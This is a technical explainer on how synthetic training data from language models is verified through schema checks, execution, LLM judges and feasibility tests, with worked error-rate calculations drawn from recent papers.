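# LLM verifiers for synthetic data: format checks, content checks and their reliability

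## What do format checks and content checks test in generated data?

Synthetic data are records written by a model rather than collected from people. A record can be a question and its answer, an instruction and a suitable response, a database query, a task for a software agent or a scenario for testing another model. Developers use these records to train models and build test sets. They usually do so because real-world data are expensive and increasingly scarce, while a large language model (LLM) can write more on request (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, 2026).

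The model that writes the records, called the generator, makes mistakes, so a verifier is used to select which records to keep. The verifier can be a short program, a second language model, or the generator itself under a different prompt. Programs are good at format checks, which test whether a record parses and fits a fixed schema of fields, types and allowed names. Content checks test whether a record's content is correct, coherent and fit for its purpose, and LLMs now usually do them.

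People could do all of these checks better than automated verifiers, but there are often too many records to read. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source NVIDIA toolkit for building synthetic datasets. One project used it to produce about 11.4 million question-answer pairs about long documents. At a minute per pair, reading them all once would take 190,000 hours, or some 95 years of full-time work. Smaller datasets also require more reading than their final size suggests, because most candidates may fail. A project on database queries generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500. Another, on web search, started from 50,000 seeds and ended with about 7,000 usable trajectories, each a recorded sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes manual assessment as preferable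 for its reliability but unscalable. People read samples instead. NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, has a preview step in which the user inspects a small batch and corrects the recipe before the full run.

### The order of the checks

A typical pipeline generates a record, checks its format, executes whatever can be executed, puts the remaining questions to an LLM, and then keeps or discards the record. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used this order for function calls. *RODS* (2026), a method for generating multi-turn tool-use tasks, also follows it, re-running every reference call on a fresh virtual machine and confirming that every function name exists before an LLM judge sees the record. Execution checks are only available for some kinds of data, since an essay question, for example, contains nothing to run.

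Running the format check, which is a program, before the LLM judge costs less because the LLM has fewer records to judge. If 400 of 1,000 records are malformed, the LLM judges 600 records when the format check goes first, but all 1,000 when the LLM goes first. The order doesn't affect which records survive if a record has to pass every check. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, write the final verdict as a product, q(y) = v₁(y) × v₂(y) × … × vₘ(y), where each check v returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A program also gives the same answer every time, which an LLM may not. *HyperTool* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, queries its LLM judge several times about each trajectory and uses the majority verdict.

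Chowdhury and colleagues run checks that need little computation while the generator is still writing. They divide generation into stages that take increasing amounts of computation, Δc₁, Δc₂ and so on, and stop at the first stage where a rule fails. If τ is the stage at which writing stops, the expected saving is the sum over all stages of Δcₜ × P(τ < t), the computation for each stage times the probability that the record never reaches it. Across five models and seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, this cut the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by 11% to 77%, with benchmark accuracy about the same or better. The accuracy result matters because a rule that rejects good records would also save tokens.

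### One request, four faults

Suppose a generator writes the request "Book a table for four at Da Marco on 27 February at 7 pm", along with the function call that an assistant should make in reply. The call is in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values:

```json
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": {"restaurant": "Da Marco", "party_size": 4,
               "date": "2027-02-27", "time": "19:00"}}
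```

The schema for this function requires a whole number for the party size and strings (text) for the other three fields.

If a booking record gives the party size as the word "four", it still parses, but the format check rejects it because the value has the wrong type. The documentation for JSON Schema, a widely used schema language, has a stricter example on its page *Type-specific Keywords*, where a schema that requires a number accepts 42 but not "42" in quotation marks. A human reader might well accept both "four" and the quoted "42" because the meaning is obvious, but the booking software may not.

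Whether a format check catches an impossible date such as 30 February depends on the JSON Schema version and the validator's settings. JSON has no date type, so dates are stored as strings, and "2027-02-30" is a valid string. A schema can label the field as a date, but by default the label is only an annotation and does not affect validation. JSON Schema's *2019-09 Release Notes* (2019) explain that validators had treated such labels so inconsistently that the maintainers preferred to leave date checking off unless a user turns it on. In a later post, JSON Schema (2025) announced that the next release would reverse this default. If the format check misses the date, the execution check should catch it when it runs real booking software, which will fail to find that day in the calendar, but a mock-up that confirms every request will miss it.

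A tool call can pass a format check and still contain the wrong value. Suppose a call to book a restaurant table gives the party size as 2, but the user asked for a different number. Because 2 is a whole number, the call runs and the restaurant holds a table for two. Stricter format rules would not catch the error. The validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for agents' tool calls, checks required fields, types, and limits such as a minimum and maximum, but 2 lies within any sensible range for a dinner party. To find the error, a verifier has to compare the call with the request, which is a content check.

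A restaurant booking request includes "and prepay the deposit", but the assistant only has one function for searching restaurants and one for booking. A correct booking call passes the format check and runs, but the deposit remains unpaid. If the generator had invented a function called `pay_deposit`, a format check against the list of allowed names would have rejected the record. A second attempt at the answer would fail too, because no available function can pay the deposit. In this case, the content check has to compare the request with the tools.

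| Fault | Format check | Execution check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party size "four" | catches it | not reached | not reached |
| 30 February | misses it, unless date checking is on | catches it | not reached |
| Party of 2, not 4 | misses it | misses it | can catch it, by comparing call and request |
| Prepayment without a payment tool | misses it | misses it | can catch it, by comparing request and tools |

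The table for two is a failure of correctness: the request is fine and the answer is wrong. The prepayment is a failure of feasibility, meaning that nobody could complete the task with the information, tools and environment provided. The difference matters for repair. A pipeline can ask the generator for a new answer to a good request, but an impossible request needs rewriting, or a new tool, or the bin. (There is an exception. Some datasets include impossible requests on purpose, to teach a model to say that it cannot help, and then a polite refusal is the correct answer.)

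Many quality measures don't separate bad tasks from bad answers. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for assessing synthetic test data for tool-calling agents, counts a record as valid if its calls or outputs accomplish the instruction, so a low score could come from either. Iskander and colleagues check separately whether the given tools can meet the request ("solvability") and whether the values in the calls match it ("parameter alignment"). One unsolvable request they found was for a new temporary email address at a particular domain, when the only tools available list domains and fetch a message by its number.

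Iskander and colleagues applied these criteria to the training sets of ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two collections of tool-use examples that their makers had generated with ChatGPT and released without a systematic quality check. In ToolBench, 18.2% of records were unsolvable and 47.9% had parameter errors, compared with 12.7% and 33.1% in ToolAlpaca. Another feasibility problem was that 20.4% of ToolBench records and 17.5% of ToolAlpaca records left out details the assistant needed, though these categories overlap somewhat. ChatGPT produced all these figures, using prompts that the researchers had tested on 50 hand-labelled records per dataset, so they are an LLM verifier's estimates and include its errors.

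### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier can err by keeping a bad record or discarding a good one. Measuring either error requires a sample of records that people have judged good or bad. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for a pipeline that generates images with matching questions and answers. Their verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, receives an image and a one-sentence statement and answers yes or no. The counts below come from their manual audit of 140 candidates.

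| | Verifier keeps it | Verifier discards it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good record** | correct accept: 99 | false reject: 10 |
| **Bad record** | false accept: 1 | correct reject: 30 |

The false-accept rate is the share of bad records that the verifier passes, here 1 out of 31, or 3.2%. The false-reject rate is the share of good records that it discards, here 10 out of 109, or 9.2%. Zhou and colleagues show an example of each error. The verifier accepted a sailboat whose bow pointed right when it was supposed to point left, and it rejected a forklift that faced the camera, as the statement said. The false-accept rate is uncertain because it is based on only 31 bad images, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%.

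Papers often call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but the terms can mislead because papers differ on what counts as a positive. Zhou and colleagues count a good record as a positive, so a false positive is a bad image that passed the check. Iskander and colleagues look for errors and count a bad record as a positive, so a false positive is a good record wrongly flagged.

Neither rate says how clean the final dataset is. That also depends on the generator. If a share b of the candidates is bad, and the verifier has a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate r, then the bad share of the kept records is

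b·a / (b·a + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

In the audit, 31 of 140 candidates were bad, and one in a hundred of the records the verifier kept was bad. If a worse generator produced 109 bad candidates and 31 good ones, about 11% of the kept records would be bad, even if the verifier's two error rates stayed the same. A verifier that looks excellent on easy material can therefore leave many errors in a dataset of hard problems.

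### From rules to LLM verifiers

Early pipelines often had no real content check. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to follow instructions using examples it had written itself. They began with 175 handwritten tasks, showed the model eight tasks at a time, asked it for new ones, and then had it write inputs and outputs for each new task.

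The filtering relied entirely on rules. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every earlier one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model could not handle, as well as instructions of implausible length, exact duplicates, and outputs that merely repeated the input. Only one rule tested correctness, even indirectly. It dropped examples that had the same input but different outputs, so it could not catch a wrong answer to an input that appeared only once.

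Filtering left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions by hand, with one example for each.

| Question in the audit | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

Nearly half of the surviving examples had something wrong with them, most often the answer. The 54% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way and rests on one person's judgment. Because the sample covers only examples that passed the filters, it can be used to estimate the bad share of the kept data but not the filters' false-accept rate, which would also require a count of the bad examples before filtering.

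Wang and colleagues thought the noise was tolerable. Most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct, and training on the whole set raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. But when they had a stronger model rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the rewritten set did 10% better in human ratings. That gain may have come from having fewer wrong answers, or also from other improvements in the stronger model's answers.

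Current pipelines keep rule-based checks and add an LLM. *SKT* (2026), which trains agents to use written instructions called skills, is fairly typical. A program first checks that the run got full marks from the task's own evaluator, ended normally and left a well-formed record of the tool calls. An LLM then checks that the agent consulted each skill before the step it was meant to guide, and applied it correctly. In NVIDIA's database-query project, five LLM critics score each candidate, and a validator checks its syntax against the particular dialect of SQL, the query language. Greco and colleagues still use only programs to check conformance to a schema, which is sensible because a program can settle that question without relying on an LLM's judgement. The example of the table for two can only be checked by judgement, and Zhang and colleagues warn that filtering with an LLM introduces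 that model's biases, including, perhaps, blind spots it shares with the generator.

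## What does a format check catch, and what gets past it?

A format check is ordinary software, so it can only apply rules that someone has written down, usually as a schema. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested small language models on a function called `create_calendar_event`, and three rules from its schema show most of what a schema can express:

- Every call must give a title, a date, a start time, a duration, an attendee and a topic.
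- The start time must be text made up of two digits, a colon and two more digits.
- The duration must be a whole number of minutes, and at least 1.

A validator works through a record roughly like this:

1. It parses the text. A missing bracket, or a friendly sentence before the JSON, ends the check here.
2. It looks for the required fields. A call with no attendee fails. Many schemas, including this one, also reject any field that they do not list.
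3. It compares the type of each value with the schema. As a duration, 30 passes and 30.5 fails.
4. It applies any limits on the value, such as a minimum, a list of allowed values or a pattern. As a start time, "half past two" fails. (So does "9:30", but "99:99" passes.)
5. It confirms that the function and its arguments exist. With one function, the schema can simply fix the name. With thousands, the pipeline looks the name up in the documentation that it gave the generator.

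The last step catches inventions that a human reader might not notice. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of a model answering in prose instead of writing a call, miscapitalizing an argument's name, and calling a function, `todo.complete`, that was not on its tool list.

As with the table for two, none of these steps compares the output with the request, so a three-hour meeting passes even if the request was for 30 minutes.

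### Constrained decoding

A pipeline can also prevent format errors while the generator is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. In constrained decoding, a program tracks the position in the schema, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this need not be slow, because the program can work out the allowed tokens for each position once per schema and then look them up. Commercial providers also guarantee output that follows the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation says developers need not worry about a missing required field or an invented value in a field with a fixed list of options.

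The guarantee covers only form. Suppose a user asks for a 30-minute meeting. At the duration field, the generator gives 30 a probability of 0.5, 180 a probability of 0.3, and a quotation mark, which would start a string, the remaining 0.2. The schema requires an integer, so the program removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by 0.8 so that they sum to 1. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.625, and that of the wrong answer rises in the same proportion, to 0.375.

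Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. If P(Y\*) is the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y\* without constraints, then with them it is

P(Y\*) / Z\*,

where Z\* multiplies together, for every token of the correct answer, the share of probability that the model had put on allowed tokens. Z\* is 0.8 in the example. It can never exceed 1, so constraints cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the correct answer itself satisfies the schema. If the model was already writing valid records, Z\* is 1 and nothing changes.

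*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fit the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. Some content errors disappeared too. In a receipt task, two models had written prices as strings, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", and when the schema forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct.

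Another task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model only ever made the search, but the record was valid with or without constraints because the schema required at least one call. Under constraints, a slightly larger model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because Chavan's scoring counted whether each parameter was present.

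Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the difference between valid and correct calls on a public benchmark of function calls. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that matched the expected function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suspects that the 5.5-point gain came from calls that were already correct but written in a form the parser rejected. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. One of them, Mistral-7B, also called a function in more than half of the cases where no function suited the request, an error that format rules can't prevent.

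### APIGen's three checks

APIGen, a 2024 pipeline for generating function calls, is the best-documented early example of running a format check, an execution check and an LLM check in sequence. Liu and colleagues collected 3,673 working functions, most of them web services. They gave a generator a few of these functions with some examples, and prompted it to write new user requests and the calls to answer them. The format checker discarded any output that did not parse, lacked a required field, or used functions or arguments missing from the documentation. The execution checker then ran each remaining call and discarded those that returned an error or timed out.

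The semantic checker, an LLM, received the request, the available functions, the calls and the results of running them. Its prompt told it to write down its reasoning and to fail the record if:

- the calls did not serve the purpose of the request, or the arguments looked wrong;
- the functions and arguments were a poor choice from those available;
- the number of calls did not match what the user wanted;
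- the results were irrelevant to the function's purpose; or
- the results contained errors or showed that a call had failed.

The last criterion is still useful after an execution check because a web service can report success but return an error message as its answer.

Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 candidates from each of four generators. The last column below is the number of candidates that failed the semantic check divided by the number that reached it.

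| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Kept | Semantic failures among records that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

(The counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000. Depending on where the other thousand failed, its share could be as high as 37%.)

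The format check removed 2% to 11% of the candidates, and running the function calls removed many more. For three of the four generators, the LLM still rejected a fifth to a third of the candidates that had parsed, named real functions and run without an error.

The figure for DeepSeek-V2, the strongest generator, is much lower. The model may have written better records, or its mistakes may have been subtler, so that the checker missed more of them. The counts fit both explanations because they include only the errors that the checker noticed. The second explanation would be more likely if the checker was a weak model or DeepSeek-V2 itself, but Liu and colleagues identify it only as "another LLM".

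In a manual audit, three people read 600 records from the released dataset, which came from the two strongest generators, and found problems in 28 (4.7%). Liu and colleagues describe these problems as minor, but they include inaccurate parameter values, which might not be minor in a real booking or payment.

The audit allows a rough estimate of the checker's false-accept rate. For those two generators, the checker rejected 9,028 records and kept 60,043. If 4.7% of the kept records were bad, about 2,800 bad records got through. If every rejection was correct, there were about 11,800 bad records in total, and the checker missed 24% of them. Because the sample was only 600 records, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 31%, and it would be higher if some rejected records were good. The audit gives a single figure for both generators, so it doesn't settle the question about DeepSeek-V2.

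Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of putting rejected records back into the training data. They trained models with 1.3 billion and about 7 billion parameters on the filtered set alone, and on the filtered set plus records that had failed the semantic or the execution check. The extra records lowered scores on a standard function-calling benchmark, especially for the smaller model. The rejected records were therefore harmful on balance, although some of them may well have been good. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the three checks were "ensuring" the data's reliability. They changed this to "improving" in the published abstract, which is more accurate given the 4.7% error rate.

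### Valid records with wrong values

Benchmarks from 2026 show the same gap in newer models. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked them to fill in the schema from the text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and transcripts of meetings. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, came top overall:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
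|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 99.3% |
| Individual values exactly right | 79.8% |
| Whole record exactly right (meetings excluded) | 46.9% |

The last figure is so low partly because errors in separate fields add up. If a record has four fields and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole record is right only 41% of the time. A typical error came from a meeting about a new product. The target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", which has the right type and sounds plausible.

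The benchmark probably overstates the problem a little. It counts only exact matches as correct, so "United States" is wrong if the answer key has "American". Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the answer key for the Wikipedia passages was wrong before they corrected the errors they found. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and the models might do better with it on. They have a commercial interest in the ranking because their company sells one of the models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth. But none of this comes close to explaining a gap of almost 20 points between the rates of valid records and correct values.

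In a smaller test on the meeting transcripts, the providers enforced the schema. Value accuracy changed little for any of the three models tested, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the share of outputs that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Enforced output can still fail, for example if it reaches the length limit before the closing bracket, but it is unclear whether that happened here.

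Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, compared two ways of asking for a valid record. Their models had to turn 995 workplace emails, such as requests for IT support or sick leave, into JSON. In one condition, the prompt contained the schema and an example. In the other, the software enforced the schema as well. Totals across all the models were:

| Outcome | Schema in prompt | Schema also enforced |
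|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated complete failures but didn't produce any more correct records. Wrong values increased, partly because an output that fails completely has no values to count as wrong. But enforcement did make some models less accurate. One 14-billion-parameter model got 433 emails fully right without it and 364 with it.

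For a data pipeline, this is an awkward trade. A record that fails to parse is easy to throw away, while a valid record with a wrong value goes on to the next check and perhaps into the dataset. Ray proposes tracking such records with a wrong-valid-schema rate, the share of all outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. In 200 calendar requests to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every output fitted the schema, whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or the software enforced it:

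| | Prompt asks for JSON | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 100% | 100% |
| Correct call | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Wrong-valid-schema rate | 8.5% | 52.0% |

Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations. One user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and got 180 minutes, though the date, time, attendee and topic were all correct. The format check passed all 17 wrong calls in the first condition and all 104 in the second, so its false-accept rate as a test of content was 100% in both.

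### Does enforcing a schema make the content worse?

Ray's result seems to contradict the formula above, which implies that enforcement can only help. Other experiments also disagree about whether enforcement helps or hurts. Verma found that asking for JSON changed accuracy on a reasoning task by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, depending on the model, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Verma concluded that the enforcement causes the harm. Nguyen and colleagues instead blame the comparison, arguing that earlier studies changed the prompt or the expected output format along with the decoding. When they kept both the same in tests of eleven open models, the models did as well or better with constraints.

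The formula suggests that something other than the removal of invalid tokens caused the 43.5-point drop in accuracy in Ray's calendar test. The model was already writing valid calls every time, so Z\* must have been close to 1, and a program that removed only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to remove. The software may have enforced something narrower than the schema, such as a particular field order or spacing, and changed what the model would otherwise have written. Ray did find that one of the other models scored differently on two serving programs that enforced the same schema.

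Nguyen and colleagues are probably right about constraints in principle, but the software that dataset builders use may not behave like the formula. A sensible precaution is to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on a small sample. Ray also suggests letting the model solve the problem in free text and converting the answer to JSON afterwards. In a small test on four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the model had to write its answer straight into the schema.

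### What an LLM verifier misses

*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to have an LLM check everything, even though format checks overlook so much. Its pipeline chooses some functions, writes a user request that needs them, and then writes the calls. At each step an LLM verifier, Qwen-Max, judges whether the result makes sense, while ordinary programs check syntax, types and structure.

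When people reviewed 100 of the verifier's judgments, they agreed with 94. Several of the disagreements involved rules that a program can check reliably. For example, the verifier sometimes accepted a number such as 2.5 where the function needed an integer. It also accepted the name of another kind of place where the function needed a city, an error that a type check would miss because both are strings.

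Zeng and colleagues let the generator retry up to three times after a failure, and 280 records still failed. These records show that format checks and content checks overlap little.

| Reason for the final failure | Records |
|---|---|
| LLM verifier only | 192 |
| Programs only | 83 |
| Both | 5 |

The pipeline could have kept 83 of these records if it had used only the LLM, and 192 if it had used only the programs. These errors were unusually persistent, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary ones. No one labeled the 280 records by hand, and some of the 192 may have been good records that the verifier misjudged. Still, a pipeline that drops its type checks and relies on an LLM verifier will let in errors that those checks could catch with very little compute.

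### Stricter schemas

A stricter schema can catch some errors that would otherwise need a content check. The calendar schema only requires a duration of at least one minute. A maximum of 120 minutes would have caught Leo's three-hour meeting, but it would also reject a real three-hour workshop and still accept 60 minutes in place of 30. Ranges are therefore most useful for ruling out impossible values, such as a negative price or a thirteenth month, rather than unusual ones.

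Nguyen and colleagues call rules of this kind validity constraints, as opposed to format constraints, and found that validity constraints gave the most consistent gains in accuracy, up to 17.4%. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of several names. For four names, a rule could require exactly four letters, which excludes many wrong answers without revealing the right one.

Rules can also connect fields, such as requiring a meeting to end after it starts or the lines of an invoice to add up to the total. JSON Schema can make one field required when another has a certain value, but it has no standard way to compare two times or add up a column, so developers write these rules in ordinary code. Such checks catch records whose fields contradict each other, but an invoice with a wrong price still passes if its lines add up to the total.

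Some errors are harder for a format check to catch because they depend on the request. Requiring at least two calls would have caught the missing email in Chavan's two-call task, but applying that rule to every request would reject correct answers that need only one call. The pipeline has to know how many calls each request needs, and finding that out normally means reading the request, which is a content check. Zeng and colleagues' pipeline gets around this by choosing the functions before it writes the request, so a program can compare the finished calls with the original list. An LLM still has to judge whether the request asks for those functions.

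### Good records that fail

Format checks also reject correct answers. In Ray's main experiment, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles, three small models gave the right answer 19.7% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 12.0% of outputs were both right and valid JSON. The format check therefore rejected about 39% of the correct answers, and four-fifths of the outputs it passed were wrong. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that, with a simple prompt, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters solved a substantial share of mathematics problems but gave none of their correct solutions in valid JSON.

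Sometimes output fails a format check because the check is too narrow. Verma's parser expected plain JSON, but one of the models wrote its function calls in its own notation, so the parser accepted only about a fifth of that model's output. This acceptance rate doesn't measure the quality of the calls, and Verma left the model out of the comparison.

A schema can also exclude the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) considers a model that has to choose from a fixed list of ten tool names. When none of the tools suits the request, the correct response is to choose nothing, but the list doesn't allow it. The guarantee in Nguyen and colleagues' formula fails here too, because it assumes that the correct answer satisfies the schema. A developer who anticipates the problem can avoid it by adding "none" to the list.

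Many malformed records are easy to recover. If a model adds a chatty introduction to its JSON, a short program can often extract the JSON, as Tenckhoff and colleagues' software did. Zeng and colleagues send the error message back to the generator and ask it to try again. Of the 11,024 records they kept, 767 had failed at least once in the step that writes the calls, and a pipeline without retries would have lost them.

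Zeng and colleagues argue that discarding such records also biases a dataset towards short requests and simple schemas. They did not measure this directly, but arithmetic supports the claim. If every field has a 1% chance of a format error, a record with five fields fails about 5% of the time, and one with fifty fields fails about 39% of the time.

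## How can a pipeline tell whether a generated task is possible?

A format check can't spot an impossible task. The request to prepay a restaurant deposit produced a correctly formatted record, and finding the fault meant comparing the request with the two available functions. That comparison is easy with two functions, but many generated tasks now give an agent a whole computer, and nobody can list everything it might try.

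One successful run shows that a task is possible, as long as whatever scored the run was right. A failed run shows much less, because the next attempt might succeed. To prove that a task is impossible, a pipeline has to rule out every route to the goal. Developers mostly rely on four tests, often in combination:

| Test | What a pass shows | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM reads the task and judges it | Nothing in the description looks impossible | Misses faults that appear only when something runs |
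| An agent tries the task in the real environment | At least one route seems to reach the goal | The program that scores the attempt is wrong |
| A model writes a reference solution and the pipeline runs it | The same, with a worked solution to keep | Tests written to fit the solution reject other correct answers |
| A strong model attempts the task, and the pipeline drops the task if it fails | The task is within reach of that model | Treats hard tasks as impossible |

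### Reading the task

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to screen tasks for agents that type commands into a Linux computer. For each task, a generator writes an instruction, a blueprint of the files and software to set up, the criteria for success and a step-by-step guide. The LLM then scores five qualities from 0 to 5, and the pipeline keeps the task only if every score is at least 4.

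One of the five is "closed-world solvability". It measures whether an agent could finish the task inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, without internet access, private credentials or special privileges. A score of 5 means the blueprint includes all the necessary data and software. A 4 allows for installing a few extra packages, and a 0 means the task is definitely unsolvable or contradicts its environment.

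This criterion should catch a task that needs somebody's password. But the LLM scores each task before its files exist, so it can judge only a description. One task in the dataset asks for a script that lists the numbers in one region of a compiled program's memory. The blueprint gives the source code to compile and states that the region will be 5,120 bytes long and start at a particular address. An LLM can confirm that 5,120 bytes hold 1,280 four-byte numbers, as the success criteria require, but checking whether the region really has that size and address requires compiling the code.

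The LLM accepted 6,884 tasks, and the pipeline built working environments for 5,723 of them. The other 1,161 (17%) had all scored at least 4 for both solvability and the completeness of the blueprint. Some of these were probably possible, since LLMs also built the environments and may have caused the failures. A working environment also doesn't guarantee that its task can be done.

In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM judge, yes or no, whether an agent could finish the task in a reasonable time, such as under an hour, on a single computer without a graphics processor. The prompt tells the LLM to reject vague tasks, tasks that need missing hardware or an external login, and unrealistic tasks such as writing a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch in C++. The LLM needs only general knowledge to reject most of these.

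### Do models notice a missing tool?

Measuring how well LLMs spot impossible tasks requires a supply of tasks that are known to be impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, make them from possible tasks with a pipeline called FeasiGen:

1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt a task with a fixed set of tools, T.
2. For each successful run, the pipeline records the set of tools that the model used: S₁, S₂ and S₃.
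3. It finds the tools that appear in every run, C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.
4. It removes them, leaving the tools in T that are not in C.

For example, if one run used search, payment and email tools, another used search and payment, and the last used a directory and payment, the pipeline removes the payment tool, the only tool all three runs used.

Another agent might find a route that all three models overlooked, so this doesn't prove that a task is impossible. The researchers therefore had people check 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks, and just over 94% of those were impossible.

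They then asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 73.9%. These are in effect false-accept rates for LLMs that judge feasibility, and they are high for a fault that should be fairly easy to see from a list of tools. A fault hidden in a file or a compiler setting would presumably be harder to notice. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

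A model that stopped at every task would get a perfect score on this measure, so a data pipeline also needs a measure of how often a model turns down possible tasks. The success rate on the original tasks doesn't show this, because a model can correctly judge that a task is possible and then fail to complete it. Some models also gave the right answer without the necessary tool, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had overfitted to these public datasets.

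### Trying the task in the real environment

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, combine reading a task with trying it. Their pipeline, VERIGEN, generates tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Each task comes with a scoring program, which inspects the computer after an agent has finished and decides whether it succeeded. A candidate goes through these steps:

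1. The proposer, an LLM with access to documentation and a live container, writes the task and its scoring program.
2. A validator applies fixed rules.
3. The judger, a separate LLM, reads the result. It considers whether the instruction is clear and meaningful and whether the logic of the scoring program is sound.
4. The checker, another LLM, tries the task in the container. It looks at the screen after each action to see whether the goal can be reached, and whether the scoring program then gives the right verdict.
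5. If a candidate fails, the pipeline can send it back for repair and another round.

VERIGEN generated more than 24,000 candidate tasks for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop software, and kept nearly 3,000. Some of the rest may have been possible but too easy or too hard. Lv and colleagues also wanted tasks of a suitable difficulty, because with their training method a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. They don't report how many candidates were dropped for each reason. Each accepted task cost about a dollar, while generating a *Terminal-World* task and building its environment cost about ten cents.

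Lv and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and counted how many of the scoring programs still ran:

| Version of VERIGEN | Scoring programs that run |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 94.5% |
| Without the rule validator | 86.2% |
| Without the repair agent | 78.1% |
| Without the LLM judge | 62.3% |

Removing the LLM judge caused the largest drop in the percentage of programs that ran, even though the judge reads the code without running it. This suggests that reading code is a good way to find broken programs. But the percentages don't measure whether the scores are right, since a scoring program that always returned "success" would also count as running.

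### Running is not the same as scoring correctly

To find out whether the scores were right, Lv and colleagues had experts inspect 160 trajectories, ten from each of 16 kinds of software. The experts and the programs agreed on 82.5% of them. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Program scores success | Program scores failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert sees success** | 100 | 17 |
| **Expert sees failure** | 11 | 32 |

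Precision is the share of accepted items that are good, here 100 out of 111, or 90%. Recall is the share of good items that are accepted, here 100 out of 117, or 85%. The programs accepted 11 of the 43 failed runs, a false-accept rate of 26%, even though precision and recall were both fairly high.

The programs did worse on the OSWorld software than on the scientific software in the audit. The experts judged 82 of the 100 OSWorld runs successful, and the programs agreed with the experts on 78 of the 100. The programs caught half of the 18 failures but also rejected 13 successful runs. A program that scored every run as a success would have agreed with the experts on 82 runs, but it would be useless for training because it could never detect a failure.

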